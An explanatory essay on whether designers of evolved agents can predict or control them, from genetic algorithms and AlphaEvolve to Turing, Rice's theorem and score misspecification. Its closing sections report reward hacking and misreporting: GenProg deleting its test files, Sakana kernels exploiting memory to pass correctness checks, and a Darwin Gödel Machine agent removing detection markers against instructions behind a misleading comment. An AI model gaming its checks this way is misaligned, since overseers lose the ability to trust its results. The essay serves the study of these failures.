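# Whether a designer who evolves agents can predict or control what they will do

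## What the designer writes and what the search writes

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled on natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes and recombination, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations. Genetic algorithms are one kind of evolutionary search, which people use for engineering design, mathematics, and producing agents (programs that sense and act on their surroundings).

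The designer of an evolved agent describes the situations in which it will have to act and writes a rule for scoring what it does there, but no person writes the rules the agent follows. How well the designer can predict or control the agent's behaviour depends first on which parts of the result they decided and which they left to chance and selection.

### How a genetic algorithm runs

Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, credits the pioneering formulation to John Holland's book of 1975, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Holland worked with fixed-length strings of characters, and that is still the easiest version to follow:

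1. The designer chooses a format for describing a candidate as data. The data for one candidate are its genome.
2. The computer fills a population with random genomes.
3. It runs every candidate in an environment, which may be simulated or real, and a scoring rule (the fitness function) turns what the candidate did into a number.
4. It picks parents, favouring high scores. Under the scheme Koza uses, a candidate with score $s_i$ in a population of $N$ can expect $N s_i / \sum_j s_j$ picks, so twice the score means twice the offspring on average.
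5. It recombines the parents, for instance by joining the first part of one genome to the last part of another.
6. It mutates the offspring by changing a few entries at random.
7. It goes back to step 3 with the new population, until some stopping rule applies. The designer keeps the best candidate, the winner.

Versions of the search differ. Koza, who evolved whole programs rather than the strings Holland used, produced 10% of each new generation by copying candidates unchanged and 90% by recombining them, without mutation. No version requires the computer to work out why a candidate scored well.

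Step 3 usually takes most of the computing time, and it is easy to split among processors. To score a candidate, a processor needs only that candidate's genome and the environment, plus the opponents' genomes if candidates play against each other, as in some of Koza's experiments. A thousand processors can therefore share a million candidates and pool the scores only when it is time to select, though the generations still have to run one after another. Being able to split the scoring this way now makes evolutionary methods practical on very large neural networks. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, worked with a relative of the genetic algorithm that perturbs a network's parameters at random. They gave the perturbations a simpler structure, which made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. Training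 reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

### A foraging agent

In a hypothetical example of this division of labour, a small agent moves around a grid looking for food. It has 10 on/off sensors, two for each of five nearby cells (left, right, ahead, and the two diagonals ahead). One sensor in each pair detects food and the other detects thorns. The agent has 4 actions: step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. The sensors have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns, and the genome is a table with one action for each pattern. The agent has no memory, so the same pattern always produces the same action.

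In every generation the computer scores a million such tables by how much food each agent collects in 500 steps on each of 20 maps. That makes 10,000 steps per agent and ten billion per generation. One processor simulating a million steps per second would need almost three hours for a generation, and a thousand such processors would need ten seconds.

The forager has a real predecessor, which Koza describes: an "artificial ant" evolved by Jefferson, Collins and others in 1990. The ant had to follow a winding, broken trail of 89 stones on a 32-by-32 grid. It could sense only the cell directly in front of it, but it had up to 32 internal states as memory. Its genome was also a table, with 64 entries that each gave an action and a next state, and it came to 453 bits. The researchers processed 65,536 ants per generation on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. After 200 generations,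 or about ten hours, one ant picked up all 89 stones in exactly the 200 steps allowed.

A designer could fill in the forager's 1,024 entries by hand in an afternoon if they knew what to put. There are $4^{1024}$ possible tables, roughly $10^{616}$. A search that runs for a thousand generations scores at most a billion of them, a tiny fraction, so it relies on good tables being similar to better ones.

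The designer decides the following:

- The representation. Here it is a memoryless table from ten sensors to four actions, so no forager from this search can remember where it has been, whatever the score rewards.
- The environment, meaning the 20 maps, the way food and thorns lie on them, and the 500 steps.
- The score. The one above counts food. Whether thorns cost anything is part of this choice, and so far they cost nothing.
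- The source of variation, which covers the mutation rate and the way the computer splices two parents' tables.
- The stopping rule, such as a thousand generations, or fifty in a row without improvement.

The designer also chooses the population size and the strictness of selection, though these matter less for what follows. The choice of representation matters a great deal. Koza used the same ant trail but replaced the table of states with small programs built from five parts: a test of the sensor, a command to do things in sequence, and the three moves. In one run, a program with a perfect score appeared in the seventh generation. His result is not directly comparable with Jefferson and Collins's, because he allowed 400 steps and they allowed 200, but his population was also far smaller than theirs.

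Nobody chooses the 1,024 entries of the winning table. Some are there because tables containing them collected more food, and others were inherited along with entries that mattered. Still others are for sensor patterns that the winner and its ancestors never met on the 20 maps, so they never affected a score and could just as well have been different. The designer does supply the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Rerunning the same code with the same seed will give the same table, and a different seed will usually give a different one. But designers don't pick a seed to get a particular table, because nobody knows which table a seed will produce until the search has run.

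The entries are therefore scored only by what the agent achieves on the maps, so an agent can score well in ways the designer did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects examples of this from dozens of researchers.

All of this assumes that a person sets the score and controls the copying, as a horse breeder does. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a breeder setting and contrast it with an ecosystem setting, in which nobody sets a score and whatever persists and copies itself spreads. The forager's search is a breeder setting. Müller and colleagues disagree with their critic Boudry about how close today's AI systems are to an ecosystem setting.

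### When a language model proposes the changes

In the forager's search, the computer mutates an entry without regard to what the entry does, and most such changes are useless or harmful. The prominent evolutionary searches since 2025 use a language model to make the changes instead. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that set the pattern for them, which Google DeepMind built as the successor to FunSearch. The genome in AlphaEvolve is the source code of a program. In each turn of the loop, the system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and some instructions. The language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to replace it. The system applies the edits, runs the user's scoring function on the resulting program, and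 saves the program and its score in the database.

The mutations therefore respect the syntax of the code and draw on the logic of the parent programs, and are "not random character flips" (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). Because the proposals are better, the search needs far fewer of them. Thousands of samples can be enough, whereas the forager's search goes through a million tables in one generation. The designer's decision about variation now includes which model to use, and the strongest model is not always the best choice. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. They guess that the weaker models' odd suggestions add useful variety.

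The designer otherwise does much the same work as before. Novikov and colleagues summarise the division of work in a diagram in which the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The user writes the scoring function and a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may alter. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the documentation for the commercial version, describes the same division. The service provides the language models, the database and the prompts, and the customer has to design and build the evaluator.

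The AlphaEvolve paper describes a search for ways of multiplying matrices that use fewer multiplications of single numbers. The researchers supplied a standard numerical optimisation program and a score based on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Over 15 mutations, the system made changes that the researchers had not specified, including rewriting the optimiser, the starting values and the quantity the program was minimising. The resulting program found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

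Specifying what the search should achieve can take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took them up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because the hours were spent stating a single problem, while the months went into finding out, through repeated runs, which problem to state.

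Even if each edit a model makes to a program comes with a reason, no person or model has planned the finished program in advance. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on 16 tasks and classified every edit. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or efficiency, or added an outside software library, were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier.

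Newer systems delegate more of the work. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the language model works as a persistent agent that designs and runs its own experiments on a program between scorings. On two design tasks, this system produced better programs than an otherwise identical one without the experiments. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) places FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in the same line of work as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the candidates are AI agents that modify their own code. The designer of such a system has delegated the production of variation to the same agents that the search is varying.

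### What it would mean to predict or control the winner

"Can the designer predict what the forager will do?" has at least four readings, and the answers need not agree.

Predicting what an agent will do may mean predicting its exact act in a given situation, such as whether the forager turns left when food is on the left and thorns are ahead. Nobody can know this before the search, but afterwards anyone can look it up in the row for that situation. Predicting where the forager will be at step 300 on a new map also involves exact acts, but it can't be done by looking up a single row.

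It may ask about success at the task. Here a designer can know a good deal while knowing nothing about the winner's rules. Koza ran his ant search 111 times with a population of 1,000 and found that 43% of runs produced a program that completed the trail. With populations of 2,000 and 4,000 the figure rose to 67% and 81%. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, then $K$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and setting this to 1% gives

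$$K = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log (1-p)}$$

which comes to about 8 runs at 43% and 3 runs at 81%. That is a respectable forecast, and it contains no information about which program will do the job. (It also rests on having done the 111 runs.)

A third reading is about how often a kind of behaviour occurs, such as the forager stepping into thorns or ending up going round in circles. A prediction that it will circle on about 2% of maps can be correct and useful even if nobody can say which maps.

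Finally, the designer may want a limit that the agent never exceeds. For example, the forager must never step into thorns on any map. One exception refutes the claim that it never does, so neither a high score nor a low frequency of violations can establish it. For the forager, the claim is easy to check. The thorns-ahead sensor is on in 512 of the 1,024 patterns. If the sensor works and none of those 512 rows contains "step forward", the limit holds. Larger systems have no such short list to check. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to evaluate increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits the search for rare catastrophic failures, so breeding can go wrong even under human control.

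"Control" is ambiguous too, because the decisions listed above all let a designer choose beforehand but differ in strength. A designer who wants agents not to step into thorns can subtract points for it, which makes tables that do it less likely to win. Or they can forbid "step forward" in the 512 rows, and then the limit holds whichever table wins, so no forecast is needed. AlphaEvolve's users can do both, because they write the score and keep the code outside the marked blocks fixed. In the matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues used the scoring step to guarantee that any method that passed was exact, by rounding each number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it.

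A designer can also test the winner after the search and discard it if it misbehaves. AlphaEvolve allows rejection during the search too, using separate calls to a language model to discard programs that lack a quality the score does not capture well, such as simplicity. Rejection requires less foresight than choosing a score, but it catches only faults that a test reveals.

A designer can also correct an agent in use, by watching it and overriding an action, replacing the table or switching the agent off. This requires that someone notice the trouble in time and that the agent not interfere with the means of correction. The forager cannot interfere, because none of the four actions its designer gave it can reach the switch. The designer would have to check this again for an agent that could do more.

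## Why writing a program does not mean knowing its output

The forager's designer wrote every line of the search that produced it. Two opposing conclusions about what the designer can know are each partly right. One is that the designer must know what will come out, since a computer only follows its program. The other is that programmers never really know what their programs will do, so an evolved agent raises no new difficulty. People were arguing about the first conclusion before anyone had built a working computer.

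### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." The forager's designer knew how to order a computer to score tables and copy the better ones, so Lovelace's claim is true of the search. It is doubtful that the claim holds for the winning table, since the designer did not know how to order a computer to forage well. If they had known, they could have filled in the table by hand.

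Turing (1950) quoted the remark and answered several versions of it, including the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result. This reply is weak by itself, since it could mean only that Turing should have been more careful. His better point was that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assuming, wrongly, that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. For example, a person can know all the rules of chess and still not know which move to play.

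Turing also gave an example that doesn't depend on carelessness. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. As he described it, the program was not random, and since he had written it, he could have worked out any reply by hand with enough patience. The difficulty is for somebody who sees only the inputs and outputs. The forager's designer is better off than that person because they can read the winning table, but they did not write it, so they are not as well placed as Turing was.

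Later in the same paper Turing proposed making an intelligent machine by building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Nobody would get the child right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. Language models now do something like this when they propose edits in AlphaEvolve. The forager's search does not, and it also replaces the experimenter's judgement with a score, so nobody looks at most of the billion tables.

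Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict to some extent what it will do. He thought this would apply most strongly late in the education of a machine of well-tried design, which suggests that the teacher's predictions would come largely from experience with similar machines. He contrasted this kind of teaching with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

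### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener (1960) also took up the argument in the journal *Science*, applying it to a learning program that people could play against. His paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it.

Wiener's main example was checkers. As he described it, the simplest game-playing program rates each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In a learning program, the programmer still chooses the factors, but the program goes back over past games and looks for the weights that fit best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers programs developed at IBM could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener concluded that such machines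 escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they can make, even one running a learned program, but he worried that they might not understand it in time. If understanding a machine's operation takes at least as long as the operation itself, people can't criticize it until after the damage is done. An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his body.

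Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* later that year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the passage.

Samuel's sentence is true if it means that a program's output follows from its code and inputs, but false if it means that the programmer must have had the output in mind. His own program is a counterexample to the second reading. He supplied the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights with which the program beat him. The forager's designer likewise did not supply the entries of the winning table.

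Wiener was right about prediction, though Samuel was also right that an unforeseen move is no evidence of a will. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had wrongly expected computers to remain severely limited. But Samuel was defending the claim that computers have done people more good than harm, which is a separate question from whether a programmer can foresee what a learning program will do.

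### Matthias's responsibility gap

It may seem unfair to blame anyone for what a machine did if nobody could have foreseen it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias based an argument about learning machines on this concern, including machines built with genetic algorithms.

He starts from the principle that people are justly responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that describes what it will do in normal use, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. But no manual can list the behaviour of a machine that changes its own rules while running, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough control, and nobody can justly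 be blamed.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. According to Matthias, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, even though it might be possible to prove that the learning procedure will eventually minimise waiting time overall.

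Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied that the gap rests on false assumptions about how technology develops and about responsibility. In her view, people who worry about a gap assume that the nature of a technology determines who can be responsible for it, when societies can develop practices that keep people responsible. She cites critics who reject Matthias's starting principle. Some point out that under strict liability the law already holds people responsible for outcomes they could not control, and others argue that answering for a dangerous product is part of being an engineer. She also says that the argument is only about future agents, but Matthias wrote that some of these machines were already in use.

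Matthias moves too quickly from the claim that nobody could predict an act to the claim that nobody had control. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. They could not predict which healthy patients would get false alarms, but they chose a design that would produce some, and choosing an error rate is a kind of control. Matthias partly concedes this in the elevator case, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without warning of the dangers. His argument is stronger where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

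Unlike the elevator, which keeps learning after the customer has bought it, the forager has a table that stops changing when the search ends, so its designer can examine and test exactly what they will release. Many systems keep learning after release, though, and Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution to the gap.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

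The obstacles so far have been effort, time and missing information, but some questions about programs are harder because no general method can answer them. Lehman and colleagues appeal to this when they explain why evolutionary algorithms can surprise the people who wrote them. They cite as well known that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them, though the theorem behind such statements is more limited.

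The halting problem asks for a method that takes any program $p$ and any input $x$ and always answers correctly whether $p$, started on $x$, will eventually stop. There is no such method. Suppose there were one, a program $H$ that always gives the right answer. Then a programmer could use it to write another program, $D$, which takes a program $p$ as its input and does the opposite of what $H$ forecasts for $p$ running on its own text:

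$$D(p) = \begin{cases} \text{run forever} & \text{if } H(p,p) = \text{"stops"} \\ \text{stop} & \text{if } H(p,p) = \text{"runs forever"} \end{cases}$$

Now run $D$ on its own text. If $H$ answers that $D$ stops, $D$ runs forever. If $H$ answers that $D$ runs forever, $D$ stops. $H$ is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to nearly everything a designer might want to know. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

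Here is how the proof goes for a property that matters to the forager: "for some input in which the thorns-ahead sensor is on, the program outputs 'step forward'". A program that never outputs anything lacks this property. Let $Y$ be some program that has it. To find out whether an arbitrary program $p$ stops on input $x$, write a program $Q$ that first runs $p$ on $x$ and, if that ever finishes, does whatever $Y$ would do with the input $Q$ received. If $p$ stops on $x$, then $Q$ behaves exactly like $Y$ and has the property. If $p$ never stops, $Q$ never outputs anything and lacks it. A reliable detector of the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties. (If the program that never outputs anything happens to have the property, use the opposite property instead.)

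So there is no universal checker that takes any program whatever and decides whether it would ever step into thorns.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they do not rule out proving exactly what a particular program will do. For example, most programmers can tell at a glance that a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

The theorems also assume that programs have unlimited memory, which agents don't have. The forager is an extreme case, because its table has only 1,024 rows and anyone can read them all.

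The ant that Jefferson and Collins evolved is less trivial because it has memory, but the same approach works. It has at most 32 internal states, 1,024 cells to stand on and 4 directions to face, which makes 131,072 combinations. If it goes 131,072 steps without picking up a stone, it must have repeated a combination while the trail stayed the same, so it is in a loop it will never leave. The trail has 89 stones, so running an ant for at most $89 \times 131{,}072$ steps, about 11.7 million, shows whether it would ever finish the trail with no time limit. At a million steps per second, that takes about twelve seconds.

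*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, points out that a machine with $k$ bits of storage can hold exactly $2^k$ different agent programs, so in principle one can find the best by testing them all. The chapter adds that this may not be feasible when $k$ is large. That is the difficulty that matters for real agents, and it arises even for the forager when the question is about a whole walk instead of a single step. Suppose the forager walks on a 32-by-32 grid in which each cell can hold food, thorns, both or neither. There are $4^{1024}$ such maps, as many as there are possible tables, so nobody can test the forager on all of them to find out whether it always collects at least ten pieces of food.

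A proof can sometimes cover every map, with no need to simulate any of them. If none of the 512 rows contains "step forward" and the sensor works, the forager never steps into thorns on any map. Programmers can work around Rice's theorem because they choose which programs to write, so they don't need to decide about every possible program. If they only use loops with a fixed number of repetitions, for instance, their programs always stop. They can also use a checker that returns either "safe" or "can't tell" and is never wrong when it returns "safe". The theorem allows such a checker, but the checker rejects some safe programs. An evolver can take the same approach by choosing a representation that is easy to check or by discarding every candidate without a proof, but may lose the best-scoring agents.

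### The random seed and Wolfram's irreducibility

A fixed random seed determines which table wins the forager's search, but the designer may still have to run the search to learn which one it is. (The seed determines the winner only if the computer does everything in the same order each time. Using scores in whatever order the processors finish can change the winner.) Each generation's tables depend on which tables survived the previous generation, and that depends on what the agents did on the maps. A search of a thousand generations takes $10^{13}$ simulated steps. There is no known quicker way to find the winning table, although nobody has proved that one doesn't exist.

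Adding a time limit to the argument about $D$ shows that no forecasting program can predict every program's output much faster than by running it. Suppose a forecaster could take any program and work out, in far fewer than $T$ steps, what it would output within $T$ steps. Then a programmer could write a program that runs the forecaster on its own code and outputs something different from the forecast within $T$ steps. This rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, but plenty of individual programs have shortcuts.

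Stephen Wolfram calls an individual system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after many steps with substantially less work than going through the steps. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he argued that this is common even among very simple systems. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

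In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, there is a shortcut for finding the colour of any cell in the billionth row, which is to compare the binary digits of two numbers, each about thirty digits long. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The result looks random, and Wolfram believes that it has no shortcut. He did not have a proof, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether anyone can compute the central column substantially faster than by running the rule.

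Irreducibility therefore has to be argued for each system, and for most systems of practical interest the argument is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. Some evolutionary searches certainly have a shortcut. If the forager's score counted the "stay put" entries in its table, anyone could predict that a long enough search would end with 1,024 of them, or close to it, whatever the seed. There is no such easy prediction when the score counts food, because an entry's value then depends on the other entries and on the maps.

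Having to run the search hardly limits the designer, who must run it anyway to get an agent, and the candidates do no harm in the meantime if they can't reach anything outside the simulation. Predicting what the winner will do in use is harder, because the designer would have to run it in situations that have not happened yet, and more computing can't make up for not knowing the inputs. An essay reprinted by Creative Computing (1977) describes an intelligent program as one whose behaviour is highly conditional on its environment, and says it is wrong to think that its programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

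### Predicting the win without the moves

A programmer can predict the outcome of a program's actions without being able to predict each action. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this with a chess program that plays better than its programmers. They can't predict each of its moves by their own judgement, because if they could, they could play as well as the program by making the same moves. But they can predict with confidence that it will beat them, because they know which positions count as a win and that the program is good at choosing moves that lead to them.

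That prediction is quite specific, because it rules out almost every way the game could finish, including all the ways in which the programmer wins. It does not cover the moves that lead there. Similarly, Matthias's elevator manufacturer has a result about overall waiting times but none about the wait on the 34th floor. Describing a machine as having beliefs and wants suits such predictions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that this kind of description is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary.

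The forecast is only as reliable as the evidence that the program is competent in the situation at hand. Wiener noticed that the checkers programs, which could beat their programmer, still played endgames clumsily. They used the same strategy throughout, and weights that suited a crowded board were less relevant when only a few pieces were left. Someone who had watched only the middle of their games would have overestimated how well they finished. For evolved agents, evidence of competence has to come from statistical tests.

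The forecast is also limited to the goal. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. Its owner can predict a great many bottles, but may not foresee going bankrupt because nobody will buy them. Likewise, the forager's designer can expect an agent that collects a lot of food, but can't tell from this what it will do about thorns, because the score ignores them.

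### Where the comparison with ordinary programming fails

Most of the points so far also apply to hand-written programs. Programmers fail to foresee the consequences of their code, the halting problem applies to it, and chess programs beat the people who wrote them. If that were all, evolving an agent would differ from ordinary programming only in surprising the designer more often.

The difference is in what the programmer knows about the code. According to an American Scholar essay on Lovelace's side of the argument, a computer "preserves our thoughts in executable form." That fairly describes a hand-written program. Somebody wrote each line expecting it to do something, and they can usually still say what. When the program goes wrong, the author can ask whether the idea was bad or the code failed to carry it out, and then fix whichever was at fault.

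Suppose a programmer writes a forager by hand and includes the rule "if there are thorns ahead, turn left". The rule covers 512 sensor patterns, and the programmer knows what the agent will do in all of them, including patterns that no map has ever produced, because the reason for the rule doesn't depend on any particular map. An evolved table might also turn left in most of those 512 rows, if turning left happened to coincide with finding food. But chance determined the contents of the rows that never affected a score. The designer can look up those rows and may find that they are right, but has no reason to expect this before looking.

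The contrast is not absolute. Large programs contain old code whose programmers left without explaining it, and when a language model makes the edits in an evolutionary search, those edits can come with reasons. But for an entry in the forager's table, the search records can show only which ancestor first had it and how the tables that inherited it scored. A designer who reads the winning table may still work out what an entry is good for, but nobody had that explanation in mind when the entry got there.

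## Choosing the environment and the score

Because nobody plans the entries of the winning table, the designer influences the agent mainly through the environment and the score. Small choices in the score can matter a lot. The forager's score ignores thorns, so suppose the designer subtracts five points for every step into them. An early, nearly random table might collect ten pieces of food and step into thorns four times, scoring −10. A table with "stay put" in every row scores 0. In the first generations, doing nothing would beat most attempts at foraging, and the population could fill up with agents that never move. With a penalty of one point, the same early table would score 6 and beat the table that stays put.

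When an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, researchers call it reward hacking.

### Falling creatures and deleted files

Lehman and colleagues asked for examples on their field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the researchers who had witnessed them as co-authors. The accounts are first-hand, but people sent them in because they were surprising, and the organisers then picked their favourites. The collection therefore shows that such surprises happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues still conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they suggest a survey as future work. They may be right, because researchers tend to fix these faults and leave them out of their papers, but nobody counted the searches that went as planned.

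One anecdote comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each creature by its average ground speed during its ten simulated seconds of life. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

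If a rigid creature ten metres tall falls flat, its middle moves five metres, which averages half a metre per second over its life, without using any joints. Every mutation that makes the body taller raises the score a little, but walking scores almost nothing until several joints move in the right order. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle at the start of the simulation before its movement counted.

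Another anecdote concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one set of experiments, the score measured how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted all the files of correct output. The scoring function gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so that candidate and all its peers received one.

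The designers thought of the files as part of the test, but the files were also part of the environment because a running program could delete them. Once the files were gone, the score no longer distinguished repaired programs from broken ones, so selection would not have favored repaired programs in later generations.

### Two cases from 2025

Searches that use language models to propose changes have the same problem. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to replace operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. A kernel was supposed to give the same output as the PyTorch code, and among those that did, faster was better. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA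 Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

Before the announcement, Sakana had already caught one exploit, in which some kernels reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the results. It missed others, however, and outside testers could not confirm the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed that some of the kernels were getting around the correctness check. The company apologised and said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code.

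*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab to the benchmark that Sakana used, describes how such an exploit can work. The kernel does nothing, but the test reads its output from a region of memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel therefore passes, and no kernel that computes the answer can be faster.

Members of the Sakana team later re-examined the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their evolutionary system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the more than 80 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times.

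Their two examples of exploits show that "cheating" covers different things. One task included a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the softmax always gave 1. The evolved kernel had that 1 written into it and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. In the other task, the PyTorch code multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix without taking advantage of the fact that a diagonal matrix is mostly zeros. The evolved kernel just scaled each row and ran 51 times as fast. Both kernels give correct answers, and the second even does what a competent programmer would do, but its speedup reflects the slowness of the PyTorch code more than the quality of the kernel.

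The other case involves the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI coding agents modify their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to make the agent's language model less often write as if it had used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had not. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output, and the scoring function penalised that.

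Agent 114 in the search scored highly without solving the problem. While creating it, its parent removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring function had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of hacking was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them didn't help here because they relied on markers that the agents could remove. The recorded code change shows the removal, but a comment describes the edit as using a structured format instead of text markers, so a hurried reviewer could have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

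### Why a larger search widens the gap

If a score is slightly wrong, a bigger search can make the result worse, because selecting the highest score also selects for whatever makes the score too high.

Suppose each candidate has a true quality $Q$, which is how well it does what the designer wants, and a score $S = Q + E$, where $E$ is an error independent of $Q$. Suppose also that $Q$ and $E$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Among a million independently drawn candidates, the highest score is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, or $4.86 \times 1.41 \approx 6.9$.

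Only half of that is real. $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for the same share of a high score. The winner's expected quality is about 3.4, and the other 3.4 is error. If the variances differ, the expected share that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

With equal variances, searches of different sizes compare as follows, in standard deviations of true quality above average:

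| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Highest true quality present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| A million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| A billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

A designer who searches more still gets a better agent here, but the gap between the agent's score and its true quality grows from 2.3 to 4.3.

This depends on large errors being as rare as they are in a normal distribution, and exploits can make them more common. Suppose the errors are as before, except that one candidate in 100,000 also finds an exploit that adds 20 to its score. A search of a thousand candidates will probably contain no exploit, and its winner has a true quality of about 2.3. A search of a million will contain about ten candidates with the exploit, and the best of those will win. Because it is the best of only about ten, its expected quality is about 1.1. The larger search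 therefore produces a worse agent with a much higher score. If the exploit also damages the agent, as deleting the target files would, the winner's quality will be even lower.

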